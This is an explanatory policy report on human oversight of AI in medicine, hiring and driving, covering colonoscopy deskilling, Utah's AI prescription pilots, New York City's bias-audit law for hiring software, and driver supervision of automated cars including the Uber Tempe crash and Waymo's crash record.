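A study of colonoscopy offers some evidence that doctors can become less skilled after working with AI. Doctors use colonoscopies to look for adenomas, growths that can become cancer, and AI can highlight suspicious spots on the video. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centers in the three months before the centers introduced AI and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The 19 doctors had each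 performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The drop of six percentage points in three months may not all be lost skill, because the study was observational and other things changed at the same time. The doctors performed 795 of the study's colonoscopies before AI was introduced and 1,382 after, including those done with AI, so they may have been more rushed or tired. The patients may also have differed. Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found without it a few months earlier. AI usually raises detection, so this suggests that at least part of the drop had a cause other than lost skill.

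The study also used adenoma detection as a proxy and didn't follow patients to see who developed cancer. A better test would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for a year, then have all of them examine patients without it.

If the finding holds up, it matters most where the law relies on doctors to catch the AI's mistakes, because those doctors need the lost skill every day. Without that duty, a doctor who always has working AI may never need the skill. A hospital could have doctors do some examinations without AI to stay in practice, but if AI finds growths that doctors miss, some patients would get a worse examination so that their doctor could better protect later ones. Practice on stored videos with known answers would avoid most of that harm.

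### When the software is the better diagnostician

Requiring a doctor to check medical AI becomes harder to justify as the AI becomes more accurate than doctors. Microsoft's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes a study the company published in *Science* in October 2026. Its system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time and physicians with reference materials were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

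Suppose a physician reviews the system's diagnoses in 1,000 of the very hard cases, of which the system gets 170 wrong. If the physician corrects 40% of those errors and wrongly overrules 10% of the 830 correct diagnoses, review removes 68 errors and adds 83, raising the total to 185. The physician would have to correct about 49% of the system's errors to offset the ones added. Even 40% is generous, because a physician who spots a wrong diagnosis must still find the right one, which physicians working alone did in only 36% of these cases.

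Giving doctors access to an AI that diagnoses better than they do doesn't make them as good as the AI. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues had 50 physicians work through written cases. Those with GPT-4 had a median score of 76% and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

There are good reasons not to remove the physician on this evidence. The journal's cases are famously puzzling, and the study used generalists where a hospital would normally call in a specialist. In a simulated case every answer comes from a file, whereas a real patient may forget a medicine, lie about drinking or look much sicker than their test results suggest, and the doctor in the room can notice. The study also compared only diagnoses and did not measure what happened to patients.

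Checking a diagnosis can also be much easier than making it. A physician who would never have thought of a rare disease can order the blood test that confirms it. So the 36% is a poor guide to how well physicians could review the system's answers if they verified them instead of comparing them with their own first guess. Oversight of a more accurate system would then be limited to checking the facts, insisting on confirmation before surgery or a dangerous drug, and finding out what the patient wants. A doctor could do this without being the better diagnostician, and a law could specify these tasks more easily than vigilance.

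California's rule fits this description in part. The professional has to consider the patient's circumstances, which the software may have no information about, and steps in where a mistake would leave a patient without care. But the rule is permanent, so if software became clearly better than insurers' doctors at recognizing necessary treatment, the doctors' wrong refusals would continue.

### Review that loosens with performance

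Utah tries to avoid that problem by reducing review once results show that the system needs less. This is sensible in principle, because a fixed review rate can do net harm once a system makes few errors. Whether it works depends on what the state measures, which is mainly how often the AI and doctors agree. The American College of Physicians objects that agreement rates alone do not establish that a system is safe to use independently.

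That objection is right, and automation bias makes it stronger. Suppose an AI system gets 10% of its prescriptions wrong, and a reviewing doctor catches 40% of these and wrongly rejects 1% of the good ones. The doctor disagrees with 4.9% of prescriptions, so agreement is 95.1% and the system passes a 95% threshold. A less attentive doctor would give it a higher score. Nolla's first stage has an advantage because two doctors review each prescription independently. If the state counts an objection from either one, two such doctors would agree with the system only about 92% of the time, and the system would fail.

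How the state counts disagreement matters just as much. During Doctronic's first five months, its own doctors agreed with 91% of the renewals that the AI recommended, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. When a doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two approved. These reviews would meet a 95% threshold only if the state used the second count. The second doctor may often have been right, but counting any approval as agreement will hide errors that only one doctor notices.

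The numbers of patients are also too small to reveal rare harm. If a treatment caused a serious adverse event in one patient in 1,000, there would be about a 61% chance of seeing none among 500 patients. This may be acceptable for Nolla because acne creams are low-risk, but it would not be for the heart medicines on Doctronic's list. The state has tightened Doctronic's pilot by removing two drugs and requiring 250 reviewed prescriptions within each group of medicines instead of 250 overall.

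When doctors review only 10% of prescriptions, the state can use those reviews to see whether the error rate is rising, but nine in ten patients get no check from a doctor. Their safety depends on the app's built-in limits and on someone reporting side effects. If the app issued 1,000 prescriptions a month and two were harmful, a monthly sample of 100 would include a harmful one about once every five months, and the reviewer would still have to recognize it. The company should also return to the first stage after a major software update, because the earlier results come from a different product.

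In the refill pilot, the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests from January through September, according to state figures that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained and Nonalgorithmic reported. In 13 of the renewals that doctors reviewed, both reviewing doctors disagreed with the AI and flagged a safety concern. The error rate can't be calculated without the number of renewals reviewed. Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing the company's results for the state. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report from about three months into the pilot, recorded no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefit.

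Agreement between the AI and a reviewing doctor also can't reveal problems that neither has the information to see. Some drugs on Doctronic's list, such as the thyroid drug levothyroxine, need regular blood tests. Researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, quoted by Nonalgorithmic, found nothing in the public documents showing that the system can see a patient's lab results. A doctor who reviews the same limited file may agree with the AI every time, and both may be wrong. Alan Smith, who chairs Utah's medical licensing board, has said that patients' conditions have often changed when they come in after six months. A visit gives the doctor a chance to find that out. Utah limits how many refills a patient can receive before seeing a clinician, which probably protects patients better than having a doctor review the same answers the AI used.

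A fair test would compare the pilot with ordinary care, which has its own failures. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle blames 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States on patients not taking their medicines, and attributes about 30% of the problem to the difficulty of getting a prescription. If that is roughly right, a refill system could do more good by making prescriptions easier to get than harm through errors. The state could randomly assign willing patients to the AI or to a doctor working alone, then compare missed doses, side effects and hospital visits. It could also give reviewers some prescriptions with planted errors, to see whether they still agree with them.

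Utah has at least not made the doctor's check a liability shield. Companies must carry malpractice insurance or insure themselves, and according to the state's FAQ, their terms may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm. Yet Doctronic's terms deny any doctor–patient relationship, cap damages and require individual arbitration, according to the *JAMA Internal Medicine* paper. Every prescription still goes out under a licensed doctor's name, though in the final stage that doctor will usually not have seen the case.

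## New York City's bias audits of hiring software

New York City requires an outside auditor to check how hiring software has treated whole groups of applicants, whereas California and Utah rely on doctors to check individual decisions. Since July 2023, employers in the city have needed a yearly bias audit to use some of this software. The tool doesn't have to pass the audit, and the employer only has to publish the results. Researchers have found few published audits, and nobody appears to have measured whether the law reduced discrimination.

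### Which tools need an audit

New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021) covers software that uses AI or statistical methods to produce a simple output, such as a score or recommendation, and substantially assists or replaces human discretion in hiring or promotion. It applies to early screening as well as the final choice.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, defined "substantially assist or replace" narrowly. Under DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), a tool meets the definition only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in another way, such as a recruiter's judgment.

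Suppose two banks use the same résumé-scoring tool. The first gives the score 40% of the weight, and an interview and a work sample 30% each, so it needs an audit. The second gives the score and the interview 40% each and the work sample 20%, and it doesn't need an audit because the score doesn't outweigh the interview. Applicants can't see these weights. The European Commission's draft guidelines would probably cover both banks, since they include any tool that materially influences the decision.

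An employer that uses a covered tool must have an audit less than a year old. The auditor can't have helped to develop or use the tool, and can't work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. But the client chooses and pays the auditor, and the city doesn't approve auditors.

The employer must post a summary of the results on its website. It must also tell applicants who live in the city that it will use the tool, and which characteristics the tool will assess, at least 10 business days before using it. The notice must explain how to request another selection process if one is available, but the employer doesn't have to offer one.

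The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use and each failure to give a required notice counts as a separate violation.

### The impact ratio

The audit's main measure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and the tool selects 200 men and 150 women. The selection rates are 20% and 15%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.15/0.20 = 0.75. The auditor has to calculate the ratio by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Black women.

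US federal regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.80 as evidence that a selection method puts a group at a disadvantage. This "four-fifths rule" is only a rule of thumb, and a ratio of 0.75 doesn't prove illegal discrimination.

Local Law 144 requires no specific action based on the results of a bias audit, according to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide for employers. In one of the worked examples in DCWP's rule, a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" gives Asian women a ratio of 0.33. An employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool unchanged without breaking Local Law 144, although federal, state and city laws against discrimination would still apply.

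Many tools score applicants without selecting anyone. For these tools, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. This measure can hide a large gap in interview rates. Suppose 500 of 1,000 men and 500 of 1,000 women score above the median, so the published ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top 200 scorers, of whom 140 are men and 60 are women, the ratio of interview rates is 0.06/0.14, or about 0.43, but the auditor doesn't have to calculate it.

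### Looking for the audits

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 Cornell University students searched for bias audits and notices from 391 employers in late 2023. They searched as a job applicant might, for up to 30 minutes per employer. They found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13, with 11 employers publishing both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

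These figures don't show that the other 373 employers broke the law. An employer with no posted audit might not use such software, might have decided that the law doesn't cover the way it uses it, or might have commissioned an audit and kept the results private. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider finds no evidence that an employer complied but can't tell whether it had to. The study can't establish how many of the 391 employers used covered tools. The 18 audits would mean 90% compliance if 20 employers did, but 9% if 200 did.

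The students also didn't submit applications, so they would have missed notices that employers sent by email. And most of the employers came from a list of those that had hired Cornell graduates, which leaves out much of the city's job market.

Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One company said it complied by not using such tools for jobs in New York City, though it used them elsewhere. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also reported that some employers had stopped using the tools even though the city wasn't enforcing the law.

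The law has therefore probably kept some software out of use. Whether this helped applicants depends on what employers used instead. The recruiters in the Joint Research Centre's experiment were biased without AI, and New York doesn't require employers to audit their recruiters for bias.

### What the published audits contain

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, in *Auditing the Audits* (2025), analyzed every audit they could find up to early November 2024. In hundreds of hours of searching, they found 44 reports containing 116 audits of particular tools and positions. Only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, had published an audit.

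Of the 116 audits, 53% reported at least one impact ratio below 0.8, whereas Wright's study had found nine such ratios out of 386. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the first is a share of audits and the second is a share of ratios. A full audit can report 23 ratios (two for sex, seven for race and ethnicity, and 14 for combinations of the two), and it counts toward the 53% if any one of them is below 0.8.

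Low ratios can also arise by chance in small groups, as with the ten women and ten men in the AI Act example, so the 53% doesn't mean that half the tools discriminate.

A high ratio isn't reliable either, because 83% of the audits lacked data on the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much these applicants could change the results. Suppose the tool selected *s* of the *n* applicants known to belong to a group, and the group of another *x* applicants is unknown. If all *x* belonged to this group, its selection rate would be between *s*/(*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*), depending on how many of them the tool selected.

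Suppose the example in which the tool selected 150 of 1,000 women also included 200 applicants of unknown sex. If they were all women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 150/1,200, or 12.5%, and their impact ratio would fall from 0.75 to 0.63. If they were all women and the tool selected them all, the women's rate would be about 29%, and men would be the group with the lower rate.

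By this method, 70% of the reported ratios could have been below 0.8. That is an extreme estimate, since the unknown applicants can't all belong to every group at once. The figure was 28% when the researchers instead assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the known ones. The city forbids auditors to fill in the missing data by inferring applicants' race or sex.

Some audits used data that had little to do with how employers used the tool. Auditors are supposed to use records of the tool's real decisions, but they can use test data when there are too few records, and DCWP sets no requirements for test data. About 16% of the reports used test data. In some cases the auditor had generated applicants' scores at random. Random scores are about the same on average for every group, so such an audit would tend to clear even a badly biased tool.

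Employers may also pool their records with other companies that use the same tool. This helps a small employer with too few applicants for a meaningful audit, but it can hide what any one employer does. A company that interviews the top 5% of applicants could publish an audit based mostly on companies that interview the top half. Gerchick and colleagues found identical results in reports from different employers, including JetBlue and Pfizer. These results appeared to come from the same analyses of tools made by the vendor HireVue.

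Compliance with the yearly requirement also seems mixed. The researchers found 25 audit reports for 2023 but found 2024 follow-ups to only 13 of them. Some employers may have stopped using the tool, but others may have let the audit lapse.

### Two complaints in two years

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of the city's enforcement during the law's first two years, July 2023 through June 2025. DCWP received only two complaints about hiring tools in that time, according to Hoodline (2026).

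One reason may be that complaints didn't reach the department. The Comptroller's staff tested the city's 311 hotline and found that 75% of their calls about hiring tools went to the wrong place, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the hotline told one caller to take the complaint to the employer. They write for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and stands to gain from stricter enforcement, but they are reporting the Comptroller's findings.

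DCWP had also checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations involving audit quality, auditor independence, the data and the posting of results. DCWP had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

No hearing has tested these potential violations, and one company could account for several. All 32 companies came from lists, compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union, of employers that had already posted an audit. They were therefore probably among the more compliant, and the review did not cover employers that published no audit.

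DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and relied on complaints because its resources were limited. According to Timko and Schmidt, it fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It promised to route complaints properly, train staff, consult the technology office and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. Better handling of complaints won't achieve much if hardly anyone complains, but DCWP declined to study why there were so few complaints, to set up a way of finding violations without them, or to fully investigate the ones the Comptroller had flagged.

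Sam Levine, formerly the head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over as DCWP commissioner early in 2026, and the mayor has given the department more money and staff. In a November client alert, *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects more aggressive enforcement and advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. Levine's AI strategy emphasizes enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's October article *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*.

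Local Law 144 seems to have produced no public cases so far. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, explains what people can report and how, but lists no investigations or penalties. A bill introduced in the City Council in 2026 would create a separate office with its own complaint portal.

### Whether hiring has changed

No study appears to have measured the law's effect on who gets interviewed or hired. Wright and colleagues concluded that researchers can't know whether the law is reducing discrimination, increasing it or making it harder to monitor. New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026) orders a study of automated hiring tools, but the study covers only their effects on the city government's own employees and has no deadline for completion.

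Researchers could send private employers pairs of fictitious applications that differ only in whether the name suggests a Black or a white applicant, then compare the gap in callbacks in New York with the gap in similar cities. They would need data from before July 2023 to tell whether the law had changed the gap in New York.

The effect could also be too small to find in citywide figures. As a hypothetical example, if employers who publish audits did 5% of the city's hiring and the law halved discrimination at those employers, discrimination across the city would fall by only 2.5%, assuming it was equally common everywhere before the law. A useful study would have to focus on employers that use the tools, but the city doesn't know who they are.

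### Why so little has come of the law

The biggest problem is probably that employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. A better metric or more complete data would improve only the audits that employers carry out. An employer can avoid an audit by giving the tool's score slightly less weight on paper, or by adding a recruiter who is free to disagree with it. As the experiments on oversight showed, involving a recruiter does not guarantee applicants a fairer decision.

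Employers also have a financial reason to keep bad results private, because a published ratio of 0.6 could help a rejected applicant win a discrimination lawsuit. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum penalty for not complying at $547,500 a year, but an employer that expects no enforcement will treat the real cost as close to zero. Auditors told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market fall below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit but not posted it.

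This would explain why Wright's study found so few low ratios. A more hopeful explanation is that some employers saw a bad result and changed or dropped the tool before publishing anything. Outsiders can't rule out this benefit, because the published audits wouldn't show it.

DCWP may also be right that few employers are breaking the law, if few use covered tools. But the lack of complaints is poor evidence of this, because most of the test calls were misrouted. Even if calls were routed correctly, complaints would be a weak trigger for enforcing this law. A rejected applicant can't check for a violation the way an overcharged customer can check a bill, and would have to know that the employer used software and how much weight it gave the score.

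The city could therefore improve both enforcement and coverage by requiring every employer that uses scoring software in hiring to register it and state how much weight the score carries. DCWP could then inspect a random sample of those employers. The Comptroller found that DCWP could investigate on its own initiative but rarely did, although Wright and colleagues believed the law gave it no such power. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers send their audits to the enforcing agency, which would publish them in one place.

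The audit's narrow metric matters more for whether compliance would help anyone. Consumer Reports, which worked on the Wright study, gives two examples in *New Research* of what can go wrong with hiring software. A tutoring company settled a federal case over claims that its software rejected women over 55 and men over 60, and a reporter who answered an AI interviewer's questions entirely in German scored 6 out of 9 for English. The New York audit would probably miss problems like these, because it doesn't cover age or test whether scores are accurate.

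Even a complete and accurate audit can reduce harm only if an applicant avoids the employer, the employer chooses a fairer tool, or a regulator or lawyer acts on the figures. Few applicants are in a position to turn down an employer over a table of ratios, and Wright and colleagues found that none of the reports explained enough to guide such a decision. Other states have legislated against the discrimination itself. Illinois has prohibited discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions since January 2026 (Cunningham and Witt, 2026), and Colorado passed a broader duty to guard against discrimination but dropped it before it applied.

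### What the city got for its trouble

The best defense of Local Law 144 is that it produced the first sizable body of public data on how commercial hiring tools treat different groups. Gerchick and colleagues turned the 116 audits into an open dataset. They could criticize the use of random test data and pooled records only because the law made employers publish audit results, and legislatures can avoid those mistakes in future audit laws.

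The law also helped create an auditing trade. Gerchick and colleagues counted 11 firms that had produced audits. A stricter law, or one that requires outside audits of frontier AI developers, would need people with that kind of experience. DCWP says it left the rules on test data open so that good practice could develop in a new field. That was reasonable in 2023, but the argument is weaker now that the city has had three years to study the results and tighten the rules.

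More auditors won't necessarily improve audits, since clients can choose among them and no law defines a failing result. One auditor rated tools as "passed" on various standards, in some cases without data on the race or sex of most applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

Some of the public data would also have been lost if volunteers hadn't saved it. Employers and auditors often posted a new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier results. This was legal because the law requires a summary of only the most recent audit.

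## Drivers as the required check on automated cars

Car crashes are much easier to count than unfair hiring decisions, so there is better data on harm from automated driving than from most other uses of AI. In most cars that can steer themselves, the driver has to watch the road and correct the system's mistakes, but investigators of several fatal crashes found that drivers had been looking elsewhere. Waymo's robotaxis carry no driver and, by the company's own analysis, have been in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. California nevertheless barred them from freeways in November 2026, after several entered a construction zone.

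### Driver assistance and driverless cars

SAE International, which writes engineering standards, classes driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot and Ford's BlueCruise as Level 2. These systems can steer, brake and accelerate, but the driver must supervise them constantly. A Level 4 system such as Waymo's does all the driving within set areas and conditions, and nobody has to sit in the driver's seat.

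Many privately owned cars now have driver assistance, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026), while cars that need little or nothing from a driver generally belong to particular services in a few cities. Companies usually test driverless cars first with a safety driver, an employee who watches the system and takes over in an emergency. A Tesla owner using driver assistance has much the same job, but without an employer setting the working conditions.

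### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigated. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her first as a vehicle and later as an unknown object and a bicyclist, and it never correctly predicted her path. Investigators quoted in WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* said Uber's design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

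The system detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it not to make an emergency stop if braking could no longer prevent a crash, and relied on the safety driver instead. At about 40 mph, a car travels 70 feet in that time, which is too short a distance to stop in, but hard braking would have reduced the speed of the impact. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic emergency braking during tests.

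The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was streaming a television show on a phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash, looked up one second before it and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and said the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system.

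It also found that Uber had contributed through poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers. The company had reduced the crew of its test cars from two people to one, and it rarely checked its recordings to see whether drivers were paying attention. Arizona contributed too, because it had no safety-focused process for approving such tests.

According to Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, prosecutors charged only Vasquez, with negligent homicide, while Uber reached a civil settlement with Herzberg's family. Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

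### Who should answer for a crash

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails. The operator protects the system and the company behind it, as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside during a collision. Htin applies the idea to Vasquez. People, including trained professionals, become worse at noticing problems when they passively watch a mostly reliable system. Before a Sriwijaya Air jet crashed in 2021, its pilots failed for several minutes to notice that the automatic throttle had malfunctioned. A law that requires constant vigilance may therefore demand something people can't reliably do and then punish them for failing.

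The Tempe crash only partly fits this description, because the safety driver, Vasquez, could probably have prevented it, and putting a phone away doesn't take exceptional concentration. But the NTSB called such prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". A company with many safety drivers should therefore expect some of them to stop watching, even if it can't predict which ones.

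The main reply to the crumple-zone argument is that somebody must be answerable. If safety drivers faced no penalty for watching television, more of them might do it, and a company could blame its software for everything. This is a good reason to hold the driver responsible, but it doesn't excuse the company. Negligence law can hold both responsible, as the formula Htin uses shows. Under the Learned Hand formula, named after an American judge, someone is negligent if they fail to take a precaution whose burden (*B*) is less than the probability of the harm (*P*) multiplied by the size of the loss (*L*).

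For the driver, *B* is the trivial burden of putting the phone away. For the company, one possible precaution is a second person in the car. In an invented example, if this person costs $40 an hour and the car covers 20 miles in that time, the precaution costs $2 a mile. If the second person would prevent one death every 3 million miles, and a court values a death at $12 million, the expected benefit is $4 a mile. The company would then be negligent for not providing a second person, whatever the driver did.

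Htin would hold a company negligent if it gave a person an oversight job without designing that job around human abilities. This rule would address the problem in Tempe quite directly. Htin would also have courts presume, after an unexplained harm, that the system's developer was negligent unless it had followed a recognized risk-management process. This presumption is weaker because a developer could rebut it with good documentation.

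After the crash, Uber put a second person back in its cars, began to monitor drivers' attention in real time and kept the factory-fitted emergency braking switched on. A safety driver could not have made any of these changes, so punishing only the driver gives the people who can make them too little incentive to do so. A victim's family may also struggle to prove what the company did wrong, because US law bars them from using NTSB accident reports in a suit for damages.

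### Tesla's stronger warnings

Regulators can also try to make drivers better overseers. The US car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), investigated whether Tesla's Autopilot did enough to keep drivers' attention on the road. NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes and set aside 489 because Autopilot was off, another vehicle was at fault, the data were insufficient or the crash was otherwise unrelated (*Autopilot System Driver Controls*, 2024). In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had enough time to respond to. At least 13 fatal crashes apparently involved foreseeable misuse by the driver.

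In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million cars for a software update. It disagreed with NHTSA's findings but agreed to add warnings, according to Electrek (2024). The update enlarged some of the warnings and increased monitoring just after a driver switched Autopilot on. It also tightened the attention checks near traffic lights and stop signs off the highway, and suspended drivers for one week if they repeatedly ignored warnings. Drivers could also choose a simpler way to switch Autopilot on and off, which was meant to prevent confusion about whether the car was still steering.

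NHTSA opened an inquiry into the fix in April 2024. Its *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla, lists 20 crashes in cars that already had the update.

| Type of crash | Before the update | With the update |
|---|---|---|
| Front of car hit something in its path | 211 (45%) | 9 (45%) |
| Driver accidentally switched off the steering | 111 (24%) | 5 (25%) |
| Loss of control on a slippery road | 145 (31%) | 6 (30%) |

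The mix of crashes hardly changed. If the warnings had greatly reduced inattention and done little else, the first type should have made up a smaller share of crashes. But 20 crashes are too few to rule out such a drop, and without the number of miles driven, whether crashes became rarer can't be judged from the counts.

In tests with the cabin camera covered, NHTSA's engineers found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. The simpler switch was off by default on cars already on the road, and drivers could change the setting while driving.

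By January 2026, 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars (98.8%) had the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) announced an inquiry into whether the update worked, but the agency appears to have published no result by late 2026.

It asked Tesla for the right data, including weekly mileage on Autopilot with and without the update. Tesla could have made a better comparison possible by sending the update to a randomly chosen half of the cars a few weeks before the rest. The other drivers would have waited slightly longer for a fix of unknown value, but regulators might have learned whether it worked.

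NHTSA has been investigating Tesla's more advanced Full Self-Driving system, which drivers must also supervise. In March 2026 the agency moved one inquiry, covering about 3.2 million vehicles, to a stage that typically precedes a recall, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026).

### Watching the driver

Some cars use a camera to check where the driver is looking, which should be harder to fool than a sensor on the steering wheel. Ford's BlueCruise uses such a camera, but it failed to keep drivers' attention in two fatal crashes in early 2024 (NTSB, *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode*, 2026). In San Antonio, Texas, a driver distracted by the car's screen hit a stopped car at about 75 mph, killing the other driver. In Philadelphia, an impaired driver going 72 mph in a 45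 mph work zone hit a stopped car, and two people died.

A brief glance at the road reset Ford's distraction timer, so a driver could look away repeatedly without a warning. The camera also couldn't tell whether a driver was looking at the road or at a phone held in the driver's view of the road. The United States has no performance standard for driver monitoring, and the NTSB wants NHTSA to require systems that can minimize disengagement and misuse.

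Such a standard would have to test what people do over weeks of driving. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that insurers fund, published a study of 14 people who used Autopilot for a month and learned to fit other activities between its warnings. They did just enough to silence the warnings, like the employer who satisfies a checklist on human oversight.

The Institute and its sister organization, the Highway Loss Data Institute, also looked for a benefit from partial automation itself by comparing crash and claims records for Nissan and BMW cars with and without it. In 2024 they reported little evidence that it prevented crashes beyond those that features such as automatic emergency braking already prevent. The researchers knew which cars had the systems but not when drivers were using them, so they could have missed a modest effect in either direction.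 No study appears to have shown that monitoring drivers lowers crash rates.

Federal crash reports can't settle the matter, because some carmakers don't learn about many of their cars' crashes. Ford, for instance, received no automatic alert when an airbag went off in one of its cars. A carmaker whose cars send back more data will report more crashes, even if its cars are no more dangerous.

### California's staged permits

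California requires a company to get permission before it removes the driver. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment, which means offering the cars to the public. To charge passengers for rides, a company also needs approval from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). CPUC approval can take months. The CPUC (2026) approved one Waymo filing in August after receiving it in January. Utah similarly reviews AI prescriptions in stages.

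According to the California Assembly Transportation Committee, 36 companies have permits to test automated cars with a driver, six have received permits to test without one, and three have received permits to deploy without one. Cruise lost its permits after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian 20 feet in San Francisco in October 2023, according to Axios' *Waymo receives approval to operate on San Francisco freeways* (2024).

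California revised its rules in 2026. Under the draft text that the California DMV (2025) published for heavy trucks, a company would have to submit an assessment of its data from tests with a driver before it could test without one. It would also need a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The new rules also set standards for remote staff and widen data reporting, according to Sierra Daily News. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* adds that emergency officials can order a company to clear its cars from an area within two minutes, and that a company that disobeys may lose its permit.

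California has long required companies testing automated cars to report collisions and how often the safety driver took over. The takeover rate is a poor measure of safety because a company can lower it by testing on easy roads or by encouraging drivers to intervene later, which defeats the purpose of having them.

Testing also can't produce enough miles to show that serious crashes are rare. If a car had the same crash rate as human drivers, *r* crashes per million miles, the chance of no crashes in *n* million miles would be *e*<sup>−*rn*</sup>, which falls below 5% once *rn* reaches about 3. By Waymo's estimate, human drivers on comparable streets have 3.77 injury crashes and 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles. A company would therefore need about 800,000 miles without an injury crash, or 14 million without a serious one, to show with reasonable confidence that its cars did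 better. The companies testing in California together drove about 9 million miles in the year to November 2025, more than half of them with a safety driver in the car. Regulators have to decide on driverless service before the most important evidence exists, so it makes sense that they can restrict a permit later.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, has now driven far enough to provide that evidence. In September 2026, it announced results for 271 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas through June. It gives the following rates of crashes in which anyone was injured, regardless of fault.

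| Area | Waymo, injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All five | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

Waymo's cars were also in about three crashes that caused serious injury or death, 95% fewer than the 58 expected of human drivers.

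The Waymo crashes come from reports that NHTSA requires, and the human benchmark comes from police records. Waymo's researchers excluded freeways from the benchmark and gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo's cars drive most. They also raised the human injury figures to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes not reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. Waymo made no such adjustment for crashes in which an airbag went off and still found 82% fewer.

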